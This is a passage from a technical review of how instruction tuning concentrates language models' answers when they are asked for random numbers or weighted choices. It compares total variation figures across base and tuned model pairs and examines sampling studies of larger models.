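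This is the usual way to define the probability of a complete text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of any string as the product of its symbols' probabilities and a final end-of-string probability. In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as an end. Ansari counted the token that ends a text, the markers that close a chat turn, and a single or double newline. Base models need the newline because they tend to finish an answer line and start another. But in a chat, a model could write a number, start a new line and add an explanation, and the method would still count this as a bare answer. The valid mass of some tuned models may therefore be too high. Ansari did not repeat the calculation without the newlines.

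In 2023 Renda and colleagues scored all hundred two-digit decimals from 0.00 to 0.99 as candidate answers and reported the candidates' total probability, which they called containment. Their candidates all had the same length, so none could be the beginning of another. They had only one pair of base and tuned models, LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers had tuned from LLaMA-7B. Because of this earlier work, Ansari's claims to be the first to compute these distributions and the first to report valid mass are not quite right. Ansari adds the stop factor, which allows answers of different lengths, and a much larger set of pairs.

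### Three ways of asking

The request was "Give me a random integer between 1 and [N], inclusive", followed by an instruction to reply with only the number. Ansari presented it to the models in three ways.

In the chat condition, a tuned model received the request in its own chat format, and its reply could begin with any text. The prefill condition was the same except that the reply already began with "Answer: ". Base models received a completion prompt, a short series of questions and answers that ended after "A:". It included two worked examples, one asking for a number from 1 to 7 with the answer 4 and one asking for a number from 1 to 12 with the answer 9. Ansari chose ranges that were not among the five tested and answers that were not the most common top choice of any base model group.

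The main comparison is between base models given the completion prompt and tuned models given the prefill. The completion prompt forces a number to come next, but an open chat does not, so comparing those two would mix the effect of tuning with the effect of forcing the answer. For example, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B had a valid mass of 0.211 in the chat condition for 1 to 30, because it usually began with a preamble. The prefill did not cause the concentration, which was similar in an open chat. Gemma 3 4B had a TV from uniform of 0.963 in an open chat and 0.966 with the prefill, and Qwen3-8B had 0.943 and 0.924.

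The remaining difference is that the base models saw two examples of the task and the tuned models saw none. Renda and colleagues found that more examples generally brought the models they tested closer to the requested distribution, so some of the gap between base and tuned models could come from the prompts.

Two earlier studies suggest that this is not the main cause. Renda and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B the same prompt, the start of a numbered list of uniform random numbers. Alpaca, the tuned model, was more likely to write a valid number, but its distribution was further from uniform. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, asked eight pairs to finish sentences about drawing a number uniformly from a short interval. They gave only the tuned models extra help, an instruction to produce probabilities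 that fit the numbers in the sentence. On average, the most probable number had 28% of the probability in the base models and 66% in the tuned ones, compared with 23% for an even choice. The tuned Mistral 7B version 0.1 was an exception, with an entropy slightly above that of an even choice.

### The range from 1 to 30

In all 15 pairs, the tuned model was farther from uniform than the base model. The increase in total variation distance (TV) from uniform ranged from 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.831 for Gemma 3 4B, with a median of 0.482. The largest possible TV from uniform over 30 numbers is 0.967.

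The table gives six of the pairs. Its last two columns convert entropy into an equivalent number of answers, so a model with a value of 10 is as unpredictable as a choice among 10 equally likely numbers.

| Pair | TV, base | TV, tuned | Change | Equivalent number of answers, base | Equivalent number of answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | +0.831 | 28.5 | 1.0 |
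| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | +0.750 | 26.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | +0.516 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | +0.457 | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | +0.241 | 15.4 | 6.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | +0.115 | 28.3 | 24.4 |

Tuning affected these models very differently. Gemma 3 4B went from a nearly even spread to giving practically the same answer every time. The tuned OLMo 2 7B still spreads its probability about as widely as an even choice among 13 numbers would. SmolLM2 barely changed.

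The change in TV can understate the effect of tuning when the base model is already uneven. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.498, so its TV could have risen by at most 0.469, and it rose by 0.241, about half of that. SmolLM2's TV could have risen much further, but it rose by only a small part of the possible increase. Ansari's results do not explain why tuning changed it so little.

The gap for Llama 3.1 8B is similar to the one Jang and colleagues found by sampling with a shorter range and different prompts.

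If tuning had no systematic effect and the pairs were independent, all 15 would move in the same direction about once in 16,000 tries. But models from one developer share data and training methods, so the pairs are not independent and, as Ansari says, the test overstates the evidence. Eight of the 15 pairs are Alibaba's Qwen models, and the other seven come from four developers. If each developer counted once, all five would agree by chance about once in 16 tries, which is weak evidence on its own. The size of the changes is more convincing than the count. A rise from 0.135 to 0.966 needs no significance test, and several developers' models show rises of more than 0.4.

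### How uneven the base models already are

Base models are often described as close to uniform, and some are. The base OLMo 2 7B had a TV of 0.063 and gave its most probable number a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.033 under a uniform distribution. Its valid mass was 0.995, so these figures cover nearly all the answers it would give. The base versions of Llama 3.2 3B (TV 0.079) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.107) were almost as uniform.

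Other base models were far from uniform. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a TV of 0.498, Qwen3-8B had 0.475 and Qwen3-1.7B had 0.445. The base Qwen3-8B gave a single number a probability of 0.199, about six times its even share. The tuned SmolLM2, with a TV of 0.260, was closer to uniform than five of the 15 base models. We therefore can't predict much about how evenly a model will choose just from knowing it is a base model. The consistent difference is between the base and tuned models within each pair.

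Size does not explain the spread. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the TVs were 0.360, 0.498, 0.235 and 0.110, which looks roughly like improvement with size. But among the Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 8 billion, they were 0.225, 0.445, 0.196 and 0.475. In West and Potts's experiment, the larger of two Llama 3.1 base models was less uniform. Ansari declined to report a size effect because models of different sizes also differ in data, vocabulary and tuning.

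### From 5 numbers to 100

The gap between base and tuned models was about the same size at every range. The medians below cover 16 base models and 33 sets of results for tuned models. Most of the tuned models appear twice, once with the prefill and once without.

| Range | Largest possible TV | Median TV, base | Median TV, tuned | Base, as a share of the maximum | Tuned, as a share of the maximum |
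|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.680 | 0.223 | 0.850 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.190 | 0.736 | 0.211 | 0.818 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.204 | 0.704 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 1 to 30 | 0.967 | 0.196 | 0.739 | 0.203 | 0.764 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.99 | 0.241 | 0.842 | 0.243 | 0.851 |

The tuned models' raw TV is highest for 1 to 100, partly because the maximum possible TV is higher there. As a share of the maximum, it is almost the same for 100 numbers as for 5, so offering a tuned model more options does not make it use them more evenly.

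The results varied widely around the medians. For 1 to 30, the middle half of the tuned results ran from 0.53 to 0.92, and the middle half of the base results from 0.11 to 0.30.

### A uniform result from 3% of the output

The base Mistral 7B (version 0.3) had the lowest TV for 1 to 30, at 0.061, but the comparison leaves out this value because the model's valid mass was only 0.027. The conditional distribution contains no information about how evenly the other 97% of its replies are spread.

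Ansari set the threshold of 0.10 before the analysis. For the range 1 to 30, this threshold also excluded both sets of results for the tuned Gemma 2 2B, whose valid mass was 0.026 with the prefill and 0.002 without it. The Gemma 2 pair would have supported the main finding, since its TV rose from 0.106 to 0.542. The tuned Mistral failed an even looser threshold because it almost never stopped after the number.

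Both versions of Mistral failed in this way, so the low valid mass may reflect something they share, such as a vocabulary that fits badly with the list of stop tokens, more than a tendency not to answer. Lovering and colleagues measured the same base model without requiring it to stop, and it gave valid digits a total probability of 0.91. Their prompts were different, so this does not prove that the stop factor caused the failure, but it shows that the model readily produces numbers. Their tuned Mistral gave valid digits nearly all of its probability, and its entropy was 1.07 bits below that of an even choice, so the missing pair would probably have moved in the same direction as the other 15.

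The valid-mass threshold of 0.10 is also fairly lenient. The base Gemma 3 1B passed with a valid mass of 0.341, so its TV of 0.178 describes about a third of its output. That value is less certain than the tuned model's TV of 0.964, which has a valid mass of 1.000. The change in TV between the two is the second largest of the 15 pairs.

### Checks on the calculation

A mistake in handling tokens can produce wrong but plausible results, so Ansari compared one calculated distribution with real samples. The check used the tuned Qwen3-0.6B in the chat condition, with a request for a number from 1 to 30 and a temperature of 0.7.

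| | Calculated | From 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Valid mass | 0.1504 | 0.1442 |
| Probability of the modal answer, 15 | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| TV from uniform | 0.7075 | 0.7280 |

The agreement is good. Only about 720 of the 5,000 replies were valid, and chance could produce differences of this size, particularly because small samples tend to overstate TV. But the test covered only one model in one condition, and it did not cover the completion prompt or the prefill, on which the 15-pair comparison relies. Ansari recommends checking at least one condition for every model and acknowledges that the study did not do so.

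Ansari ran many of the models on both a PC with an Nvidia graphics card and a Mac Mini, which round numbers differently because they store them in different 16-bit formats. At a temperature of 1, the median TV between the two machines' distributions for the same model and prompt was 0.019. The results therefore have some numerical error, though no sampling error. Even the smallest change from tuning, 0.115 for SmolLM2, is about six times the median difference between machines.

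Seven models did not have this second check because they ran only on the Mac. Both versions of Gemma 3 4B and the base Gemma 3 1B returned no valid probabilities on the Mac, for reasons Ansari did not find, so the two largest changes in the study were measured only on the PC.

### Spellings, reasoning and scale

Ansari scored only the standard way of splitting each number into tokens, so each calculated probability is a lower limit. For example, a model whose vocabulary has a single token for "17" can still write "1" and then "7". Vieira and colleagues point out that models give some probability, usually tiny, to every non-standard split, although these never occur in training text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* that leaving out the alternative splits changes the log-likelihood of a text by no more than 0.5% in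 most cases, with larger gaps for long, complex words.

Numbers up to 100 are short, so the effect here is probably negligible. If every two-digit number lost 1% of its probability in this way and one-digit numbers lost none, a perfectly even model would appear to have a TV of about 0.002 for the range from 1 to 30.

The treatment of Qwen3 matters more, because its four pairs make up over a quarter of the comparison and by default these models write out a block of reasoning before they answer. Ansari closed that block in advance. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) also switch Qwen3's reasoning off in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, where they use a similar list of valid numbers with end tokens as a training target. With reasoning on, the probability of 17 would be a sum over every possible line of reasoning that ends in 17, and there are too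 many to list. The Qwen3 results therefore apply to a mode that users have to select, and the method cannot show whether reasoning first would make the choice more or less even.

The models are also small, with no more than 8 billion parameters each, and outsiders cannot get the probabilities the method needs from the large commercial models. Lovering and colleagues found the same concentration in models of up to 34 billion parameters, and West and Potts found it at 70 billion, so the effect does not seem to disappear with size. Estimating its strength in today's largest models requires sampling their answers.

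Ansari used a single English wording for nearly everything, and small changes to a prompt can change the answer a lot. The tuned Qwen3-1.7B gave 12 a probability of 0.807 in an open chat, but gave 15 a probability of 0.993 when "Answer: " was already in place.

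## Which numbers gain and lose probability after tuning

Two models can be equally far from uniform and still favour different numbers. To find out which numbers gain and which lose, Ansari used the same 16 base models and 33 sets of tuned results. For each model, Ansari added up the probability on a set of numbers and divided the total by the share that set would have under a uniform distribution:

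$$r(S) = \frac{\sum_{n \in S} P_{\text{cond}}(n)}{|S|/N}$$

Here $|S|$ is how many numbers the set contains. A ratio of 1 means the set gets its uniform share. For example, in a request for a number from 1 to 30, the numbers 10 and 20 have a uniform share of 2/30, or 0.067, so a model that gives them a total probability of 0.033 has a ratio of 0.5. The ratios in this section are medians across models, at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

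These ratios are harder to interpret when a tuned model puts most of its probability on one number. The tuned Gemma 3 4B almost always answers 17 and leaves at most 0.0004 of its probability for 10 and 20 together, so their ratio is at most 0.006. Any other pair of numbers that excludes 17 would have a similarly low ratio. A tuned model can therefore have a ratio near zero for some numbers because it strongly favors another.

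### The first and last numbers

Ansari compared the probabilities of 1 and of the highest number in each range with the average probability of the numbers in between. Base models returned these two end numbers at 0.30 to 0.60 times that average. The ratios were 0.32 for 1 and 0.30 for 30 in the range 1 to 30, and 0.36 for 1 and 0.41 for 100 in the range 1 to 100. Tuned models almost never returned either end number. Their highest median ratio was 0.0007, for 5 in the range 1 to 5, and the medians were below 0.0001 at every longer range.

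On the range from 1 to 5, tuning does more than concentrate probability on one number. A typical tuned model gives 3 a probability of about 0.88. If the other four numbers split the rest evenly, 1 would get about 0.03, but its measured ratio puts it near 0.00003. Almost all of the remainder goes to 2 and 4. Tuning has strengthened a preference that the base models already had.

There are exceptions among both base and tuned models. The base Gemma 3 1B's most probable number from 1 to 30 was 30, though its probability was only 0.065. Jang and colleagues asked six larger tuned models for a number from 1 to 100, 200 times each. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned 1 most often, in 33% of calls, while the other five most often returned numbers between the endpoints.

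### Round numbers

Ansari left the highest number out of the round-number sets because 20, 30 and 100 are endpoints as well as multiples of 10, and including them would have counted the endpoint effect twice.

| Range | Multiples of 10, base | Multiples of 10, tuned | Other multiples of 5, base | Other multiples of 5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| 1 to 30 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
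| 1 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

Base models gave multiples of 10 about the share of probability they would have under a uniform distribution, and gave the other multiples of 5 slightly more than their uniform share. Tuned models gave both groups less than their uniform share, and gave multiples of 10 almost no probability. Ansari concludes that tuning creates this pattern, since the base models don't show it.

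The evidence for avoidance is weaker here than for the endpoints. The first set contains only 10 in the range 1 to 20, and only 10 and 20 in the range 1 to 30. It contains nine numbers in the range 1 to 100, but concentration alone could produce a low median there. A model that put all its probability on one number picked blindly from 100 would miss those nine numbers 91% of the time, so the median over many such models would be 0.00 without any avoidance. The other multiples of 5 are a useful comparison because there are ten of them and they kept 0.16. A set of nine or ten unremarkable numbers would have been a better comparison, but Ansari's tables don't include one.

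For 1 to 100, tuned models also favoured multiples of 10 less often than base models did. The most probable number was 50 in four of the 16 base models and 10 in two more, while at least 24 of the 33 tuned results had a favourite that was not a multiple of 10. For 1 to 30, none of the 15 tuned models in the paired comparison favoured a multiple of 10. But three of them favoured 15 and one favoured 25, so tuned models do not reliably avoid multiples of 5.

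### Odd numbers

Tuned models at first appear to strongly prefer odd numbers. In the range 1 to 5, with the endpoints excluded, they gave odd numbers 4.40 times their uniform share.

The only odd number between that range's endpoints is 3, which was the most probable answer in 30 of the 33 tuned results. The ratio of 4.40 is the probability of 3, 0.88, divided by its uniform share, 0.20. It therefore measures the models' preference for 3 and gives no evidence about odd numbers in general. If the models had favored 4, the same calculation would have shown a strong preference for even numbers. Comparing odd and even numbers member by member gave 7.32 at this range for the same reason.

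Models' tendency to avoid round numbers also inflates the gap between odd and even numbers, because every multiple of 10 is even. Ansari therefore removed the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's most likely number, rescaled the remaining probabilities, and compared the average probability of an odd number with that of an even one. The ranges 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 have too few numbers left for this comparison.

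| Range | Odd against even, base | Odd against even, tuned | Tuned results that lean odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 1.09 | 1.64 | 21 of 33 |
| 1 to 30 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 21 of 33 |
| 1 to 100 | 1.16 | 2.09 | 27 of 33 |

If each result leaned odd or even by chance, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 12 would occur about one time in six. Only the range 1 to 100 shows a consistent lean, and all 16 base models already had a slight one there.

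That lean depends heavily on a few numbers. When Ansari removed each model's top two numbers, the tuned median for 1 to 100 fell from 2.09 to 1.47, and removing the top three lowered it to 1.20. The most common favourite in this range, 42, is even, and removing it can leave an odd number as the new favourite. Jang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4o, which returned 42 in 78% of calls, and 37 in 52% when told not to pick 42.

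Ansari ran the same controlled comparison for prime numbers and got 2.10 in tuned models for 1 to 30. After the controls, the only non-primes left in that range are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3. A model that gives primes extra probability and a model that gives multiples of 3 less would produce nearly the same result, so Ansari doesn't choose between the two explanations.

### Whether tuned models keep the base model's favourite

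At the two shortest ranges, base and tuned models mostly agree on a favourite. At longer ranges they don't.

| Range | Most common favourite among base models | Most common favourite among tuned results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 (13 of 16) | 3 (30 of 33) |
| 1 to 10 | 7 (11 of 16) | 7 (28 of 33) |
| 1 to 20 | 15 (5 of 16) | 14 (12 of 33) |
| 1 to 30 | 17 (6 of 16) | 17 (14 of 33) |
| 1 to 100 | 50 (4 of 16) | 42 (13 of 33) |

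For short ranges, tuning mainly strengthens a preference that most base models share, as West and Potts found with 7 in Llama 3.1. Sampling studies agree on these ranges too. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six tuned models for numbers in seven languages. The usual answers were 3 and 4 for 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100. One of those last three leads in only nine of Ansari's 33 tuned results.

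In the individual pairs, 17 does not look like another inherited preference, although it appears in both columns for 1 to 30. The table below gives the probability of 17 as a multiple of its uniform share, 0.033, for six of the 15 pairs.

| Pair | 17, base | 17, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.92 | 29.99 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.97 | 28.71 | 17 | 17 |
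| OLMo 2 7B | 1.14 | 5.69 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | 2.09 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.63 | 0.10 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.34 | 0.01 | 17 | 15 |

The probability of 17 rose after tuning in ten of the 15 model pairs and fell in the other five. Gemma 3 4B did not favor 17 before tuning but returned it almost every time afterwards. In Qwen3-1.7B, 17 was the most likely number before tuning and had almost no probability afterwards.

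Only three of the 15 pairs (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B) kept the same favourite after tuning. Randomly shuffling the 15 tuned favourites among the models would produce about 3.5 matches on average, so for this range a base model's favourite doesn't help predict its tuned version's. The probability of 17 fell after tuning in four of the six models whose base version favoured it, and rose in eight of the nine whose base version favoured another number.

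Some of these changes are less notable because the base model had only a slight preference. In base OLMo 2 7B, whose distribution was nearly uniform, 19 led 17 by less than 0.01, so a small change in probability was enough to reorder them. The three base models that gave 17 a probability above 0.15 are a better test. After tuning, the preference for 17 remained in only one of them.

The favourite also varies within one developer's models. The four tuned Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, favoured 25, 15, 17 and 17. It can also vary for a single model. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, scored Qwen3-8B after its own lead-in to the answer and found probabilities of 0.53 for 15 and 0.47 for 17, whereas Ansari used "Answer: " as the lead-in and found 0.957 for 17. Huang and Liu also found that Qwen3-4B, asked for a number from 1 to 40, returned 17 in 2% of sampled replies,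 and that switching off one neuron raised this to 77%. They had searched for a neuron with this effect, so the result shows that a small change can make the tuned model return 17 much more often, but it doesn't explain why the model normally returns it so rarely.

The models' favourites overlap somewhat, however. Among Ansari's small tuned models, the four most common favourites from 1 to 100 were 42, 73, 47 and 53. Among the larger models that Jang and colleagues sampled, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash favoured 42, GPT-5.4 favoured 73, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 70B favoured 53. These larger models gave their favourite in anywhere from 11% of calls (GPT-5.4) to all 200 (Claude).

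### One base model, many distributions

Ansari gave each base model a single prompt, but a base model's preferences depend a lot on the prompt. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested this with the OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B families. They started each reply with one of 100 openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening. The base models' distributions varied widely with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, the opening made little difference, and the distribution was close to one the base model had produced with one of the 100 openings.

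On this view, tuning selects a favourite that the base model already had under some prompt. That is compatible with Ansari's numbers, since a favourite that looks new under one prompt may be an old one under another. But Samanta and colleagues identified the matching distribution only after tuning, by choosing the one of the 100 closest to the fine-tuned results, and a fairly close match is not very surprising with that many candidates. They list predicting the matching distribution before training as an open problem. The match was also incomplete for 1 to 500, where probability did not concentrate on the matching distribution's main numbers.

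They also report that a distribution from one family's base model could predict the tuned behaviour of the other family. Both sets of tuned models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar training data may explain this.

### Comparison with human number choice

In 1976 the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka suggested that people tend to pick 7 because they want an answer that looks spontaneous, and so rule out the endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3. Ansari compares the models with this explanation. Tuned models clearly avoid endpoints too, and they lean towards odd numbers when choosing from 1 to 100. They also avoid round numbers, which the explanation does not mention.

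Tuned models do not avoid the midpoint either. In the range 1 to 5, it is their most probable answer. For longer ranges, Ansari left out multiples of 5 and ranked the number nearest the middle, such as 16 for 1 to 30, against the other interior numbers. In tuned models, it fell slightly below the middle of the ranking only for 1 to 100. A number's rank does not fall just because another number takes most of the probability, so this test avoids the concentration problem. It would also have been a good way to check the round numbers.

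The numbers that tuned models favour match human choices only in the case of 7. People often call 17 the most common human pick between 1 and 20, but in that range tuned models mostly favoured 14 or 13, and 17 was the top choice in only two of 33 results.

Coronado-Blázquez attributes models' favourites to human bias in the training text, without examining that text. Ansari treats this as a hypothesis that nobody could test on these models because none of them has public post-training data, but at least one does. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the data for all three of OLMo 2's post-training stages among its releases, and *SmolLM2* (2025) names the datasets used to tune that model. A researcher could search OLMo 2's data for requests for a random number, count the numbers given in reply, and check whether 17 is common. Ansari did not do this, and Huang and Liu also leave open how number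 preferences arise from training.

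## Coins, weighted choices and other requested odds

Almost every request so far asked for equal chances. A model can do well on these without using the odds in the prompt, as long as it gives the allowed answers similar probabilities. Uneven odds, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, are a harder test because the model has to turn the numbers in the prompt into matching probabilities.

Jang and colleagues tried both kinds of request on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B (version 0.3) and Qwen2.5 7B, each in a base and a tuned version. They set five targets:

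- an even choice from 1 to 5
- a fair coin
- a 70/30 choice between two options
- a two-peaked choice among five options, with odds of 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40%
- a lopsided choice among five options, with odds of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10%

Each model answered 200 separate calls per target at a temperature of 1. Only the base models' prompts began with three worked examples. The table gives the total variation distance (TV) between the answers and the target.

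| Target | Llama, base | Llama, tuned | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Qwen, base | Qwen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 1 to 5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | below 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Fair coin | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 | below 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 70/30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Two-peaked | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Lopsided | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
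| Mean | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned model was further from the target than its base in 14 of the 15 comparisons, though Llama's two scores on the two-peaked target are too close to tell apart. A second run with a different random seed gave similar means of 0.21 and 0.33 for Llama, 0.16 and 0.45 for Mistral, and 0.22 and 0.54 for Qwen.

The difference in prompts explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. In a separate run, the team gave the tuned Qwen the same three-example prompt as its base. The tuned model's mean was 0.46 and the base model's was 0.20, a gap about a quarter smaller than the one in the table. GPT-4o barely improved, from 0.52 to 0.50, when the team showed it 20 example answers in the requested proportions.

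### The same score on different targets

A model that always answers A when the prompt asks for 70/30 is off by 0.30 on each option, so its score, half the sum of these differences, is 0.30. A model that always answers 3 when the prompt asks for an even choice from 1 to 5 scores the maximum of 0.80. The second score is nearly three times the first, even though each model gives a single answer every time.

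Sampling noise also differs between targets. With 200 calls, the share of an option with probability $p$ typically misses by about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}}$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is 0.023. Half the sum over five such options is about 0.06, so a perfect sampler would score about 0.06 on the even choice from 1 to 5. It would score about 0.03 on the coin.

The next table gives the typical scores of three hypothetical models after 200 calls. The first samples perfectly. The second spreads its answers evenly over the options, whatever the stated odds. The third always gives the most likely answer, or the same one of the tied answers if several are equally likely.

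| Target | Perfect sampler | Even spread | One answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 1 to 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Fair coin | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 70/30 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Two-peaked | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Lopsided | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen's scores match the last column on every row, so it almost certainly gave the same answer every time for each of the five targets. Its 0.30 on the 70/30 choice is therefore not a better result than its 0.80 on the even choice.

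The base models' means, 0.19 to 0.20, match the column for a model that ignores the odds, which weakens the panel as evidence that base models can follow requested odds. On the lopsided target they scored 0.30, 0.32 and 0.36, no better than an even spread, and on the two-peaked target they did only slightly better than an even spread. The base models did not necessarily spread their answers evenly, since we can't tell from a TV which answers a model gave. But most of their advantage over the tuned models on the five-way targets could come from concentrating less on one answer.

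The 70/30 choice is the best evidence that base models use the requested odds. Mistral scored 0.03, as good as a perfect sampler, and Qwen scored 0.08. A model that ignored the odds would have scored about 0.20, unless it happened to favor the right option by the right amount.

Jang and colleagues count a TV above 0.20 as a failure. By that rule, each base model fails the two uneven five-way targets, the tuned Llama fails four of the five targets, and the other two tuned models fail all five. The cut-off is more lenient for some targets than others. For example, a model that answered a 70/30 request with a fair coin flip would have a TV of about 0.20 and pass about half the time.

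### Two results that don't fit

The tuned Llama scored 0.02 on the 70/30 choice, where its base scored 0.15. It gave the first option in roughly 70% of calls, about as close as 200 draws can show. It is more likely that the tuned model's own preference happened to fall near 70% on this prompt than that tuning taught it to follow stated odds. The same model missed the fair coin by 0.41, giving one side about 91% of the time, and a model that could follow odds in general would do at least as well on the coin. Swapping the two options would test this, but the team reports a swap only for GPT-4o.

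The tuned Mistral scored 0.73 on the two-peaked target, worse than a model that always answers 1. The target gives 1 and 5 a probability of 0.40 each, and a model that answered only 1 or 5, in any proportion, could not score above 0.60. To score 0.73, the tuned Mistral must have answered 2, 3 or 4 in more than 70% of calls, although the prompt gave those numbers a combined probability of only 20% and excluded 3 altogether.

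So tuned models do not always collapse onto the answer the prompt makes most likely. Mistral's behaviour would fit a strong tendency to choose a middle number, like the preference for 3 that Ansari found in nearly all tuned models asked for a number from 1 to 5.

### How GPT-4o handles stated odds

Jang and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4o, which has no public base model. It output 5 when told to always do so. For each of five targets with uneven or split odds, it gave the same answer in at least 98% of 200 calls. One of these targets asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 every time, which followed the instruction to avoid the middle numbers but not the even split.

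A swap test shows that the stated odds affect GPT-4o's answer. With A at 70% and B at 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. With the odds reversed, it answered B in all 200. In effect, the model treated a request for a weighted choice as a question about which option is more likely. However, it was accurate when asked to write out the odds.

The wording of the request affects the odds even for a coin flip. GPT-4o returned heads 85% of the time when asked simply for a random coin flip, and the same side in about 97% of calls when asked for the fair coin in the five-target panel.

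The team also tried to get round the problem with an algorithm that programmers use to make weighted choices. It has three steps:

1. Lay the options end to end on the line from 0 to 1, so that A covers 0 to 0.70 and B covers 0.70 to 1.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Return the option that contains the number.

GPT-4o wrote these steps out and still answered A every time on the 70/30 choice. Its "random" numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so none fell in B's range. The arithmetic was right in every case. On the even choice from 1 to 5, the model also failed in another way, because its final answer matched the number it had written down only 37.5% of the time.

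A model that can run code or receives a random number from outside could avoid the bad draw in the second step, but it would still have to apply the odds correctly.

### Larger tuned models

The same team also tested its five targets on the larger tuned models that it had asked for a number from 1 to 100. The last three columns below give the TV for the coin, the TV for the 70/30 choice, and the average TV over all five targets.

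| Model | Most common answer, 1 to 100 | Different numbers given | Coin | 70/30 | Mean of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78%) | 15 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (89%) | 4 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 18 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 8 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
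| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 59 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the requested odds overall, but it was still far from random. A perfect generator asked 200 times for a number from 1 to 100 would return its most common number six or seven times. GPT-5.4 returned its most common number 22 times. Its mean TV of 0.29 was also worse than the 0.20 that an even spread would score.

Success on one request does little to predict success on another. Gemini 3 Flash's coin flips were nearly fair, but it answered 42 in 91% of calls when asked for a number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time on four of the five target distributions. On the fifth, which had two peaks, it scored 0.24, so no single answer made up more than about 64% of its calls.

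Despite its lead, GPT-5.4 did poorly on a harder benchmark. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) asked models to sample from 448 distributions, and GPT-5.4's answers passed a statistical test comparing them with real draws for only about 15% of the distributions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed for about 5%.

### Why these results can't show the effect of tuning

The table shows how much tuned models differ from one another, but not how far tuning moved any of them, because it contains no base models. GPT-5.4's 11% could come from a nearly uniform base model that tuning made slightly worse, or from a base model with a strong favourite that later training flattened. The six models also differ in size, age, data and training method, any of which could produce the spread. A tuned model's result can mislead on its own. Ansari's tuned SmolLM2, for example, came closer to uniform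 than several base models.

A much larger survey, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), also left out base models. Bruckner gave 165 models ten one-word tasks, including a coin flip and random numbers up to 10 and 100, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Each task ran in four languages, usually 30 times, with reasoning switched off. The most common answer made up a median of 71% of replies. That median includes tasks that didn't ask for randomness, such as naming a favourite colour, so it is only a rough guide to how models handle requested odds.

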